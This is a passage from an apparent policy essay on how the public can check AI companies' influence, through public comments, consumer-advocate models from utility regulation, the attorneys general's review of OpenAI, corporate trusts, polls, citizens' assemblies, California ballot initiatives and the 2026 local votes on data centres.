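According to the paper's abstract, universities and government bodies also provide more legal evidence than businesses, but the detailed results show a clear difference only for trade associations and civil society groups.

Some scholars fear "information capture", in which companies gain control of a decision by submitting more technical material than anyone else can handle. If AI companies were doing this through public comments, businesses should have cited the most research, but they cited less than every group except individuals. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that comments alone are a means of information capture. Trade associations complicate this finding because they often represent the same companies and cite far more law. Self-citation was also concentrated, with 38 commenters making 55 percent of all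 self-citations. Of these commenters, 13 were civil society groups and ten were businesses.

Counting citations can't show whether the evidence was good or how a commenter used it. A technical report on a developer's website may fall into the same "website" category as a news story. Many of the 40 proceedings never led to a regulation, so the researchers could not test whether the evidence influenced one. Companies that can reach officials in other ways, such as private meetings, also have less need to cite evidence in their comments.

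Studies of other federal rules suggest that comments have limited influence. Love, whose work Tran and colleagues summarise, examined 854 rules from 2017 to 2023. When agencies cited a comment, they made no accompanying change to the binding text about two-thirds of the time. Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments, including many they reject, to protect their rules in court. *When Will They Listen?* reports that, in rules with large economic effects, agencies made changes on 42 percent of the issues that commenters raised. They did so more than half the time when commenters only wanted clearer wording, but much less often when commenters wanted changes of substance.

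Mass comment campaigns are no better at changing rules. In *Are Agencies Responsive to Mass Comment Campaigns?*, Prasad compared campaigners' requests with the Environmental Protection Agency's later rule changes. The changes fully matched the requests in 19 percent of the comments and did not match them at all in 54 percent.

### Giving a public group the regulator's powers

Commenters can only make requests, but Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, propose giving a public interest group much of the regulator's own power, an arrangement they call tripartism. They wanted to solve a dilemma in enforcement. An inspector who deals with the same firm year after year can learn to trust it, overlook trivial breaches and get better results at lower cost. But that familiarity also makes capture and bribery easier. Agencies can rotate their inspectors to prevent corruption, but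 then they lose the benefits of cooperation.

Under tripartism, the group would have three powers:

1. It and all its members would see all the information that the regulator sees.
2. It would have a seat at the table when the regulator and the firm negotiate.
3. It could sue or prosecute the firm under the same law as the regulator.

Workplace safety is the simplest example. By the early 1990s, most Australian states had moved towards letting elected union representatives accompany inspectors, attend the meetings afterwards and receive the reports. If an inspector wrongly let a dangerous machine keep running, the representatives could pursue the case themselves.

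Ayres and Braithwaite treat capture as something a firm buys with lobbying, favours or bribes. A firm has to win over only the regulator when no one else can punish a violation, but when several other groups can sue, it has to win them all over too, because any of them can bring the case. Suppose lenient treatment is worth $10 million to a firm, and winning over each overseer costs $3 million. Capturing the regulator alone leaves the firm $7 million ahead. If two other groups can sue, the total cost rises to $9 million, and a third group raises it to $12 million, which is more than the lenient treatment is worth. If one of the groups can't be bought, the firm wastes whatever it spends on the others.

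Somebody still has to watch the groups. Ayres and Braithwaite would keep the position open to challenge rather than add another guardian above the groups, because that guardian would need watching too. Rival groups could compete for the seat, and since every member could see the regulator's information, members could accuse their leaders of selling out and replace them.

A critique called *Self‐interest and responsive regulation* argues that this underrates the subtle influence of interest groups. The arithmetic above is open to that objection because it assumes a firm must pay for each group separately. Three AI safety groups that shared a major donor, or needed the same developer's permission to study its models, might all soften their positions at once.

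A group can also be too aggressive. If it sues over every technical breach, even by firms that have found a better way to reduce harm than the rules require, those firms will stop cooperating. Ayres and Braithwaite cite a study of 34 American states in which workplace safety enforcement was less effective where workers were more involved. They doubt the study proves much, because it measured involvement by the number of complaints, and weak enforcement may cause workers to complain.

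Two of their qualifications matter for AI. They warn that legal rights are of little use to a group that can't afford technical and legal help. They also designed the simple version, with a single group representing the public, for enforcing existing rules, and thought it too narrow for writing new ones. Much of the dispute over AI safety is still about what the rules should be, so several groups with different concerns would need to take part.

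### Consumer advocates in utility regulation

American electricity regulation already puts part of this idea into practice. State commissions set the prices that many electric companies charge. In a rate review, a commission decides which costs the company may recover, how much profit it may earn on shareholders' money and how to divide the bill among households, shops and factories. When energy prices rose rapidly in the 1970s, customers demanded better representation. NARUC, the association of state utility commissioners, explains that a commission must balance the interests of customers and companies, while a consumer advocate must focus on customers.

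*The impact of consumer advocates on regulatory policy* (Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller, 2013) reports that 33 states have created publicly funded consumer advocates since the early 1970s. The governor appoints the head of the office in 15 of those states and the attorney general in seven, while the rest use other methods, such as appointment by a legislative committee. The office has no vote on the commission's decision, but it has the right to see everything the company files, present its own witnesses and appeal to the courts. The commission can't simply ignore the office's evidence, because a court may overturn a decision that has no reasonable basis in the record.

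In 2006 Commonwealth Edison, an Illinois electric company, asked to raise its rates by $337 million a year and earn an 11 percent return on shareholders' money. The Citizens Utility Board, a consumer advocate, hired an expert who used a different valuation method and argued for a much lower return. The state utility commission's staff recommended 10.19 percent. The commission did not adopt the expert's figure, but it set the return at 10.045 percent, below its staff's recommendation.

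Advocates do this with small staffs and budgets. Fremeth and colleagues put the average in 2009 at 10 to 15 staff and a budget of $1 million to $2 million, and Ivey Business School gives figures of 15 staff and $2 million. The money can come from the state budget or a fee on utility bills, according to NCEP (2022). Some non-profit advocates also rely on donations or membership dues.

California has a public advocate and also pays outside groups that take part in its utility proceedings. A group can recover reasonable fees for its lawyers and experts if it made a substantial contribution to the decision and would otherwise have faced significant financial hardship. The utility pays the group and recovers the money through its rates. Each customer therefore pays a tiny sum for advocacy that hardly any of them would fund voluntarily, which avoids the problem Olson described. But a group must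 do the work before it knows whether it will be paid, and the commission that decides on the payment may be one whose proposals the group has just opposed.

### What the advocates achieved

Fremeth and colleagues studied all 1,349 major rate reviews of American electric companies from 1980 to 2007. They used data over time and a statistical method meant to separate the effect of advocates from other differences between states that might also affect rates. They estimate that commissions allowed returns 0.45 percentage points lower in states with advocates. That meant $7.9 million, or 3.7 percent, less operating income for the average company. Even if an advocate's office affected only one company, that sum would be about four times the office's budget.

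Companies also faced fewer rate reviews in states with advocates, perhaps because they put off asking for increases they expected to have to defend. RMI, a non-profit energy research group, cites a 2013 estimate that advocates' work in some states cut the average household's electricity bill by $42 a year.

Not all of these savings are a gain for society as a whole. Part of the money moves from shareholders to customers, and a return set too low could discourage a company from maintaining its network. Advocates also shifted some costs from households to shops and factories.

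Companies still earned generous returns after most states had advocates, so the advocates were at best a partial remedy. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis estimate that American consumers may pay $2 billion to $20 billion a year more than they would if allowed returns had fallen in line with capital markets. They found that regulators raise returns quickly when the cost of capital rises but lower them more slowly when it falls.

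The work has also become harder. Katz and Schneider (2023) describe thinly staffed offices dealing with increasingly complicated technology and with growing divisions among the customers they represent, now that some households have solar panels. An advocate can lose its funding too. Fremeth and colleagues knew of no state that had abolished its office, but RMI cites Georgia state senators as saying that their state's office disappeared in the 2008 budget cuts. A later bill to restore it did not pass.

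### The attorneys general and OpenAI

The elected attorneys general of Delaware and California have played a similar role in AI, although the law gave them the chance almost by accident. OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware non-profit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. In 2024 it planned to free its business from the non-profit's control. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that under state law the attorney general represents a non-profit's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI means "all of humanity". California's attorney general supervises charitable assets held in that state.

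Kathy Jennings of Delaware began her review in October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser. After she and Rob Bonta of California pressed the company, OpenAI dropped its original plan. It proposed instead to turn the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and to leave the non-profit in charge. In October 2025 both officials agreed not to object, in return for several commitments:

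- The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- A safety committee of the non-profit's board can stop the release of a model, even one that passes the company's own risk thresholds.
- The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings and receive its papers.

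The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) adds some ways to check. Senior company staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every three months, and members of a foundation committee every six months. The foundation must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or mission, or to a weakening of its own rights. If the attorney general hires experts to review such a change, the foundation pays them, much as California utilities pay for consumer groups' experts. Either side can take a dispute to a court in San Francisco.

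The two attorneys general got much more than most commenters do because they had legal authority over a deal that OpenAI wanted to complete. They would not have had that authority over a developer that had never been a non-profit. But their agreement gives them no say over individual models. The 21-day notice applies to changes in who controls the company, not to dangerous releases. The conditions also bind only OpenAI, so they are not a shared safety agreement.

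### Trustees inside the companies

The OpenAI Foundation has stronger powers on paper than either attorney general. It can appoint directors, halt releases, and block a change to the company's mission or a sale of the business. Its main weakness is that the same people can sit on its board and the company's. Only two of the foundation's directors, including the chair of the safety committee, have to stay off the company's board. The rest may have to decide, as foundation directors, whether to overrule decisions they made as company directors. California's only specific remedy for this is yearly training on their separate duties. The foundation also owns a large stake in OpenAI, so a decision that hurts the company reduces the money the foundation has for charity.

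Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the non-profit's control "is illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Its board did try to exercise control in November 2023, when it dismissed Sam Altman as OpenAI's chief executive. Most of the staff threatened to leave, he returned within days, and three of the four directors who had voted against him lost their seats. A board with the legal right to overrule a company may still be unable to do so if the staff and investors refuse to accept its decision.

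The safety committee did not stop OpenAI from releasing Astra in September 2026, despite the testers' doubts about Astra's safety. The committee may still have asked for safeguards or supported the earlier pause in training, but the public can't easily tell because the commitments do not require it to publish its decisions.

According to Anthropic's 2023 announcement, the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company and hold a special class of shares that lets them elect some of its directors, and eventually a majority. They also receive notice of certain major decisions, but have no direct power to stop a release. The trustees choose their own successors. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the arrangement without the trustees' consent, but Anthropic did not specify the required majority in the announcement.

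The trust has used its power to appoint directors, including the technology executives Jay Kreps in 2024 and Reed Hastings in 2025. Those appointments show that the appointment process works, but not whether the trust's directors would resist management on a decision that mattered to investors.

| | Attorneys general | OpenAI Foundation | Anthropic's trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Represents | Beneficiaries of the non-profit; people of California | OpenAI's mission to benefit humanity | Anthropic's public-benefit mission |
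| Can block | Changes to OpenAI's structure, by going to court | Releases, changes of mission, sale of the company | Nothing directly; elects directors who can |
| Who can remove it | State voters | Nobody outside; its board chooses its own members | Trustees choose successors; a large majority of shareholders can change the trust |
| Known use of its power | Kept the non-profit in control in 2025 | Dismissed Altman in 2023, then reversed | Appointed directors |

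Trustees may be independent of shareholders without representing the public. People who disagree with how the foundation or the trust interprets its mission can't vote its members out. Trustees also control only one company, so if they halted a release, they would face the same problem that led Anthropic to give up its promise to pause. This gives them good reason to favour a shared agreement, but they can't make other companies sign one.

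### What an advocate for AI safety would need

A public advocate could argue for limits on every developer at once if there were a proceeding to join. A utility advocate has influence because a commission must hear the evidence and justify its decision. The White House accord had no such process. New York's new AI office, which can write rules and charges developers for its costs, would be a more natural place to start.

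The office would need a larger budget than a utility advocate because AI companies compete for the same experts. For example, 20 staff at an average of $400,000 each would cost $8 million a year, and another $4 million could pay for lawyers, computing power and outside tests. If five developers split the total equally, each would pay $2.4 million, or 0.012 percent of revenue for a company with sales of $20 billion. In the earlier invented example, $20 million of campaigning shifted the chance of passing a $10 billion rule by ten percentage points. If the office's $12 million were equally effective per dollar, it would shift the chance by six points, which would be worth $600 million to the public. The law would have to fix the levy for several years at a time so that legislators could not quietly close the office, as Georgia's reportedly did.

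The advocate would also need to see each draft when the companies did and attend the same meetings. Civil society groups were guaranteed neither when Europe's code was being written. Access to confidential test results is harder to arrange. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted every member of a public group to see what the regulator saw, so that members could catch their leaders making bad deals. Such wide access would be reckless if the documents described how a model could help someone make a biological weapon. A few staff could read such material under binding confidentiality rules, as chemical weapons inspectors do, but the public would then have to trust the advocate's judgement more.

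Standing would let the advocate submit evidence that the regulator must answer, appeal against a weak rule, and sue a developer if the regulator failed to act. Under California's SB 53, only the Attorney General can seek a penalty. To discourage needless lawsuits, the law could require the advocate to give the regulator 60 days' notice before suing, as the Clean Water Act requires of citizens who sue polluters.

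A governor who wanted to attract AI companies might appoint a timid advocate, so the choice should not belong to one official. The governor could choose from a list drawn up by consumer, labour and scientific bodies, with the legislature's approval. The advocate could serve a fixed term of, say, six years and be removable only for misconduct. Banning the advocate from owning shares in AI developers, or working for one soon after leaving office, would reduce the temptation to favour them, but it would also shrink the pool of candidates.

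Even a well-funded and honest advocate would have to decide what the public wants. Electricity customers mostly want lower bills, but they disagree about who should pay for the network. People disagree much more about AI. Some would accept a long delay in new medicines or cheaper services for a small reduction in the risk of disaster, and others would not. A law could require the advocate to focus on preventing catastrophic harm, but an expert in model testing has no special knowledge of how much delay people would accept to prevent it.

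## Citizens' assemblies, polls and ballots

A government can use a poll, a citizens' assembly or a ballot to find out how much delay people would accept for more safety. A poll records the quick opinions of a sample. A citizens' assembly gives a smaller group, chosen by lot, time to study the question before answering it. A ballot lets voters decide. Companies can try to influence all three through the wording of a poll, the briefing of an assembly, or the drafting and advertising of a ballot measure.

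### Safety against speed

Reuters and Ipsos polled 1,277 American adults online in the four days to 20 September 2026, just over a week after Amodei published his essay. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 73 percent thought AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm. Fifty-five percent thought a slowdown in AI development would be a good thing, 13 percent thought it would be a bad thing, and the rest were unsure or did not answer. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Poll* gives the margin of error as three percentage points.

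The poll also asked people to choose between developing AI "safely and responsibly" and keeping the United States ahead of other countries. Respondents chose safety by 73 percent to 23, but hardly anyone opposes developing AI responsibly, and they were not told what would have to be given up to do so.

In 2025, Gallup and a think tank, the Special Competitive Studies Project, ran a nationally representative survey that asked Americans to choose between keeping AI rules and developing AI faster. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports that 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules for safety and data security "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly". Only 9 percent preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. In April 2026, Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters about stricter rules that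 might let China overtake America in AI. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that a majority still chose stricter rules, and that more Republicans favoured them than opposed them.

About half of Gallup's respondents thought companies should work together on a common set of rules, and about half thought the government should write rules for them. Only 16 percent would let each company write its own rules. Seventy-two percent wanted independent experts to do the testing, and 37 percent wanted the companies to do it.

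### Why a large majority can carry little weight

Gallup did not ask which rules people wanted, which is most of what negotiators argue about. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) shows how much the answers can depend on the options offered. The institute (AIPI), which also polled Californians on SB 1047, surveyed 1,007 likely voters from online panels in June 2026. Eighty-two percent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. When the same voters had to choose between mandatory safety standards and a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, 66 percent chose the standards and 21 percent the ban. When the alternative to the ban was no regulation, 63 percent chose the ban.

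Campaigners for a pause can quote the first or third result, and companies that oppose one can quote the second. The survey also found 86 percent in favour of a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems, but didn't specify how it would work. In the fight over SB 1047, legislators had to decide whether a developer must be able to shut down copies that other people had downloaded, and the survey result doesn't help answer that question.

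Politicians also care how strongly people feel. Suppose a legislator has 300,000 voters and 73 percent of them want stricter AI rules. If only one in a hundred of those 219,000 people would change their vote over it, the legislator risks about 2,200 votes by siding with the industry. A well-funded super PAC might turn more voters than that against the legislator.

Few senior congressional staffers expected AI to be a top issue for voters in the midterms. When Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked them in the spring to name the three issues that would matter most, 6 percent named AI or data centres and 93 percent named the cost of living. Their view may already have been out of date. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reports that Blue Rose Research found AI had become a bigger election issue than guns, climate change or abortion,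 and the November exit poll also suggested that AI and data centres mattered to many voters. Staffers help write the laws, so their beliefs about voters affect the text even when those beliefs are wrong.

### How a citizens' assembly works

Organisers of a citizens' assembly usually invite thousands of randomly chosen people, then draw lots among those who accept so that the final group resembles the population in age, sex, region and education. Members meet for several days or weekends. They receive a briefing, question experts and interest groups, discuss the evidence in small groups and vote on recommendations. Organisers often pay them so that people with little money or time can attend.

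Members also have more reason than ordinary voters to study a safety rule, because each has one percent of the votes in an assembly of 100.

A government can also connect an assembly to a binding decision. Ireland's parliament asked an assembly of 99 citizens and a chair to consider the country's constitutional ban on abortion. In 2017 the assembly recommended changing the ban, and about two-thirds of voters approved the change in a referendum the next year.

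AI companies have mostly tried looser forms of public consultation. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that experiments with public participation, asked about 1,000 Americans what rules a chatbot should follow. Participants used an online tool called Polis to contribute 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them. The organisers removed duplicates and irrelevant statements and turned those with wide support into a list of principles. About half of these overlapped with Anthropic's own list. Anthropic then trained a model on the public's list. That model showed less social bias than one trained on the company's list and did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics.

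| Exercise | Who commissioned it and set the question | Participants | Briefing and discussion | Duty to act on the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for a chatbot, 2023 | Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project | About 1,000 Americans | No | None |
| Panel on AI in Europe, 2024 | Belgian government | 60 residents chosen by lot | Yes | None |
| Views on model behaviour, 2025 | OpenAI | Over 1,000 people in several countries | No | None; OpenAI chose which changes to adopt |

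Only the Belgian panel was an assembly in the usual sense. The two company exercises were closer to elaborate polls, and both concerned how a chatbot should behave. Neither company asked the public how fast it should develop its models or when it should refuse to release one. Acting on those answers could have cost the companies far more, though they would have been free to ignore them.

### Objections to assemblies

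Whoever writes the briefing can steer the result. Most assembly members arrive knowing little about frontier AI, and many of the people who know most work for developers or used to. A briefing that focused on medical discoveries would probably produce a different recommendation from one that focused on the Hugging Face attack. Organisers can reduce this risk by having supporters and opponents of regulation agree the briefing, publishing it in advance and letting members call their own witnesses. AIPI did something similar when it worked out a poll question on SB 1047 with a sceptic. These steps help protect members against slanted evidence, but neither side can include what developers know about their models if the developers withhold it.

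Voters cannot remove assembly members who choose badly. This would be a serious objection if the assembly made law, but it is weaker when elected officials must respond publicly to its recommendations, or when voters make the final decision, as in Ireland. Because members are not career politicians, they need no campaign money. Companies also cannot spend years building relationships with them, since nobody knows who they will be until the draw.

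The sample is also small. With 100 members chosen at random, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so a vote of 55 to 45 is weak evidence of what the whole country would conclude after the same discussion, while a vote of 80 to 20 is much stronger evidence.

The complaint that a national assembly would be deciding on a global risk is harder to answer. An accident at an American developer could harm people in India or Brazil who had no seat in the assembly. Several countries could put the same question to their own assemblies, which would at least show their negotiators where the answers agreed. But no government would have to follow the results, and the countries with frontier developers might have the least interest in asking.

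Even so, assemblies are well suited to the question that a public advocate cannot answer alone. Members could hear estimates of the yearly risk, debate how far to trust them, and say whether halving that risk would be worth a two-year delay in new medicines. Few people could give a considered answer to that question in a telephone poll.

### California's initiative on children and AI

Californians can put a law on the ballot if they collect enough signatures. In late 2025 Common Sense Media, a non-profit that campaigns on children's use of technology, proposed an initiative on chatbots after Newsom vetoed a bill the group had written. OpenAI answered in December with its own initiative. Jefferson Public Radio's *OpenAI, childrens’ advocates join forces on California initiative to protect kids* (2026) says that OpenAI's version mostly repeated a law Newsom had signed that October, while Common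 Sense wanted new bans. Each measure provided that the one with more "yes" votes would win. Critics accused OpenAI of trying to block stronger protection, because voters who wanted to protect children might have picked the weaker measure by mistake.

In January 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media merged their ballot proposals. The joint measure would have required chatbot companies to estimate users' ages, undergo independent audits for risks to children, and stop their systems from encouraging emotional dependence. It left out Common Sense's proposed ban on minors using chatbots capable of erotic talk. OpenAI promised the campaign at least $10 million, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Common Sense Media back AI safety ballot*.

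The measure would have amended the state constitution, so it needed about 875,000 signatures (some reports give 546,651, the requirement for an ordinary law). State Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote the 2025 chatbot law, welcomed the agreement between the two sides but thought legislators should handle the matter. Only another statewide vote can change a constitutional amendment, a drawback for rules about a technology that changes every few months.

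The rules eventually came from the legislature. On 10 September 2026, less than two months before the election in which the initiative's sponsors had hoped to put it to voters, Newsom signed "Adam's Law", named after Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after allegedly receiving coaching from ChatGPT. Forlini (2026) writes in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* that the law requires age verification, parental controls, crisis support and limits on advertising to children. It also makes companies liable if they fail to take reasonable measures against several kinds of harmful output, including sexually explicit material and romantic role-play. This restores part of what Common Sense gave up in the merger.

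OpenAI supported the final bill after negotiating with its authors. An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon were "equally involved". Anthropic obtained an exemption because it does not allow users under 18. A person familiar with the talks called them intense but could not disclose which points were most contentious, so outsiders cannot tell what the companies won. With the initiative, outsiders could compare both versions and see what had been removed.

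The initiative may have had most of its effect as a threat. After the veto, Common Sense had little to bargain with until it could offer voters a popular measure that OpenAI would have had to spend heavily to defeat. Raine's death and his parents' lawsuit were also pushing legislators to act, so the law was not due to the initiative alone.

Few groups could make the same threat, because gathering the signatures typically costs millions of dollars. Companies can also use initiatives. In 2020, Uber, Lyft and other gig-work companies spent $200 million on a successful initiative that exempted them from giving drivers full employment benefits.

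Alexander Oldham, a Californian with no campaign experience or money, filed two initiatives to create state watchdogs that would hold AI companies to their promises, including those about releasing advanced models securely. SFist's *East Bay Man Scraps Ballot Measures Due to Pressure from OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI looked into his background, found that his stepsister was a senior employee at Anthropic, and asked the state's campaign watchdog to investigate. Oldham said he had written the measures himself, with help from chatbots, and that the connection was a coincidence. Anthropic said it had no part in the measures and opposed them. Oldham withdrew both, blaming "threats and intimidation from primarily OpenAI".

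OpenAI's question was legitimate, because voters need to know who is behind an initiative. But Oldham had only wanted to raise awareness and had little chance of collecting the signatures. As with the subpoenas to non-profits, the inquiries took the company little effort, but Oldham found them hard to bear.

### The data-centre votes

On 3 November 2026, far more people voted on a part of the AI industry. The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* counts 41 local measures on data centres in ten states, though other trackers count up to 46. The side that wanted limits won 40 of the 41. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people, where voters rejected a requirement for public hearings on large industrial projects.

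Many of these measures only cap the electricity a new site can use, often at 25 megawatts, or stop approvals for a period such as 180 days, though some headlines wrongly called all of them bans. State law often protects projects that already have permission. Voters in the Ohio cities of Urbana and Hubbard did pass bans, with 76 and 77 percent of the vote, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. One Kansas measure, described in The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026), bans data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day. The ban lasts ten years unless voters reverse it.

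Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that more than half of the measures began with citizens' petitions. It also quotes an activist group's claim that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1. The group has an interest in reporting a high ratio, but even a much lower one would make the results remarkable, because Olson would have expected the public not to take part.

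The difference is that a data centre affects people who live near it, who can see the building, hear the fans and read their electricity bills, whereas an advanced model might harm anyone, at some unknown time. Residents also know which council will decide on a data centre, and when. Jamil Davis, who organised voters in northern Florida, told Mother Jones that people brought up utility bills and data centres almost every time he knocked on a door.

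Suppose a data centre would cost each of a town's 3,000 residents $5,000 over ten years, and a $20,000 campaign would raise the chance of stopping it by ten percentage points. If the residents split the cost of the campaign equally, each would pay less than $7 for an expected benefit of $500. A resident who paid for the whole campaign would expect to get back only 2.5 cents on the dollar, but that is more than 100,000 times the citizen's return in the earlier example of the $10 billion safety rule.

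Now suppose that one household next to the site would lose $300,000 in home value. The campaign is worth $30,000 to that household, so it would pay the whole $20,000 itself. The town would then be what Olson called a privileged group. Frontier safety depends so heavily on donors partly because nobody has a large enough individual stake in it to fund a campaign alone.

### Do these fights distract from the companies' power?

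In *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders sympathise with the local campaigns but worry that they leave out a greater danger, the concentration of wealth and political influence in AI companies. These companies hope to capture the value of whole industries, from software to law and medicine. Schneier and Sanders suspect that the companies would rather argue about data centres than about this power. A developer can lose some proposals and still force through the ones that matter. In Saline Township, Michigan, officials rejected a data centre backed by OpenAI and Oracle, but the developers sued and obtained a settlement that let them build it.

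They want campaigners to also demand state regulation, a tax on AI computing, limits on corporate money in politics, and AI systems developed under public control.

Figures in Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* support their doubts. More than 300 local bans had delayed only three projects, with a combined capacity of 2.3 gigawatts, equal to about 6 percent of the 38 gigawatts the industry expected to open by 2027. The National Law Review adds that limits on new sites make existing ones more valuable, because their owners face less competition. A local ban could therefore help a company that built early, much as the closed airline market helped the established carriers in Stigler's day.

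The main reply had appeared two months before their essay. Taylor and Levin (2026), in *The fight against AI datacenters isn't just about tech*, call data centres a choke point, one of the few places where people without money or connections can make an AI company listen. They cite 48 projects worth about $156 billion that local opposition blocked or stalled in 2025, far more than the three in Tom's Hardware, probably because their count includes projects held up by protests and lawsuits as well as formal bans. Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026) also treats a moratorium as leverage for democratic control of AI, not as the final goal. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would use a moratorium this way, halting construction nationally until Congress regulated the harms.

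Some evidence suggests that opposition to data centres partly reflects concern about AI. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 57 percent preferred banning local data centres to allowing them with no AI rules. Support for the ban fell to 38 percent when the alternative was to allow data centres whose AI systems had to meet safety, security and job-protection rules. If people had cared only about noise and water use, the AI rules should have made little difference, although some may have chosen the regulated option because it sounded like a compromise.

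A few winning candidates also connected opposition to data centres with wider concerns about AI. Crowell & Moring note that William Lawrence, a Democrat from Michigan, built his campaign for Congress around opposition to a local data centre and also called for a pause in AI development. Abdul El-Sayed, who won Michigan's Senate race after speaking out against data centres, proposed an independent AI safety agency and a ban on superintelligence.

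Schneier and Sanders are less persuasive when they treat the argument over catastrophic risk as mostly marketing by rival companies. Companies do profit from the idea that their products are immensely powerful, but the attack on Hugging Face, two days after their essay appeared, was not a marketing stunt.

Their worry about distraction is strongest where a company can pay to end the dispute. Technology companies have already joined a "ratepayer protection pledge", promising to cover the cost of the power they use. If they keep that promise, many neighbours will have lower bills and less reason to attend the next meeting, but the rules for the AI models in the data centre will not have changed.
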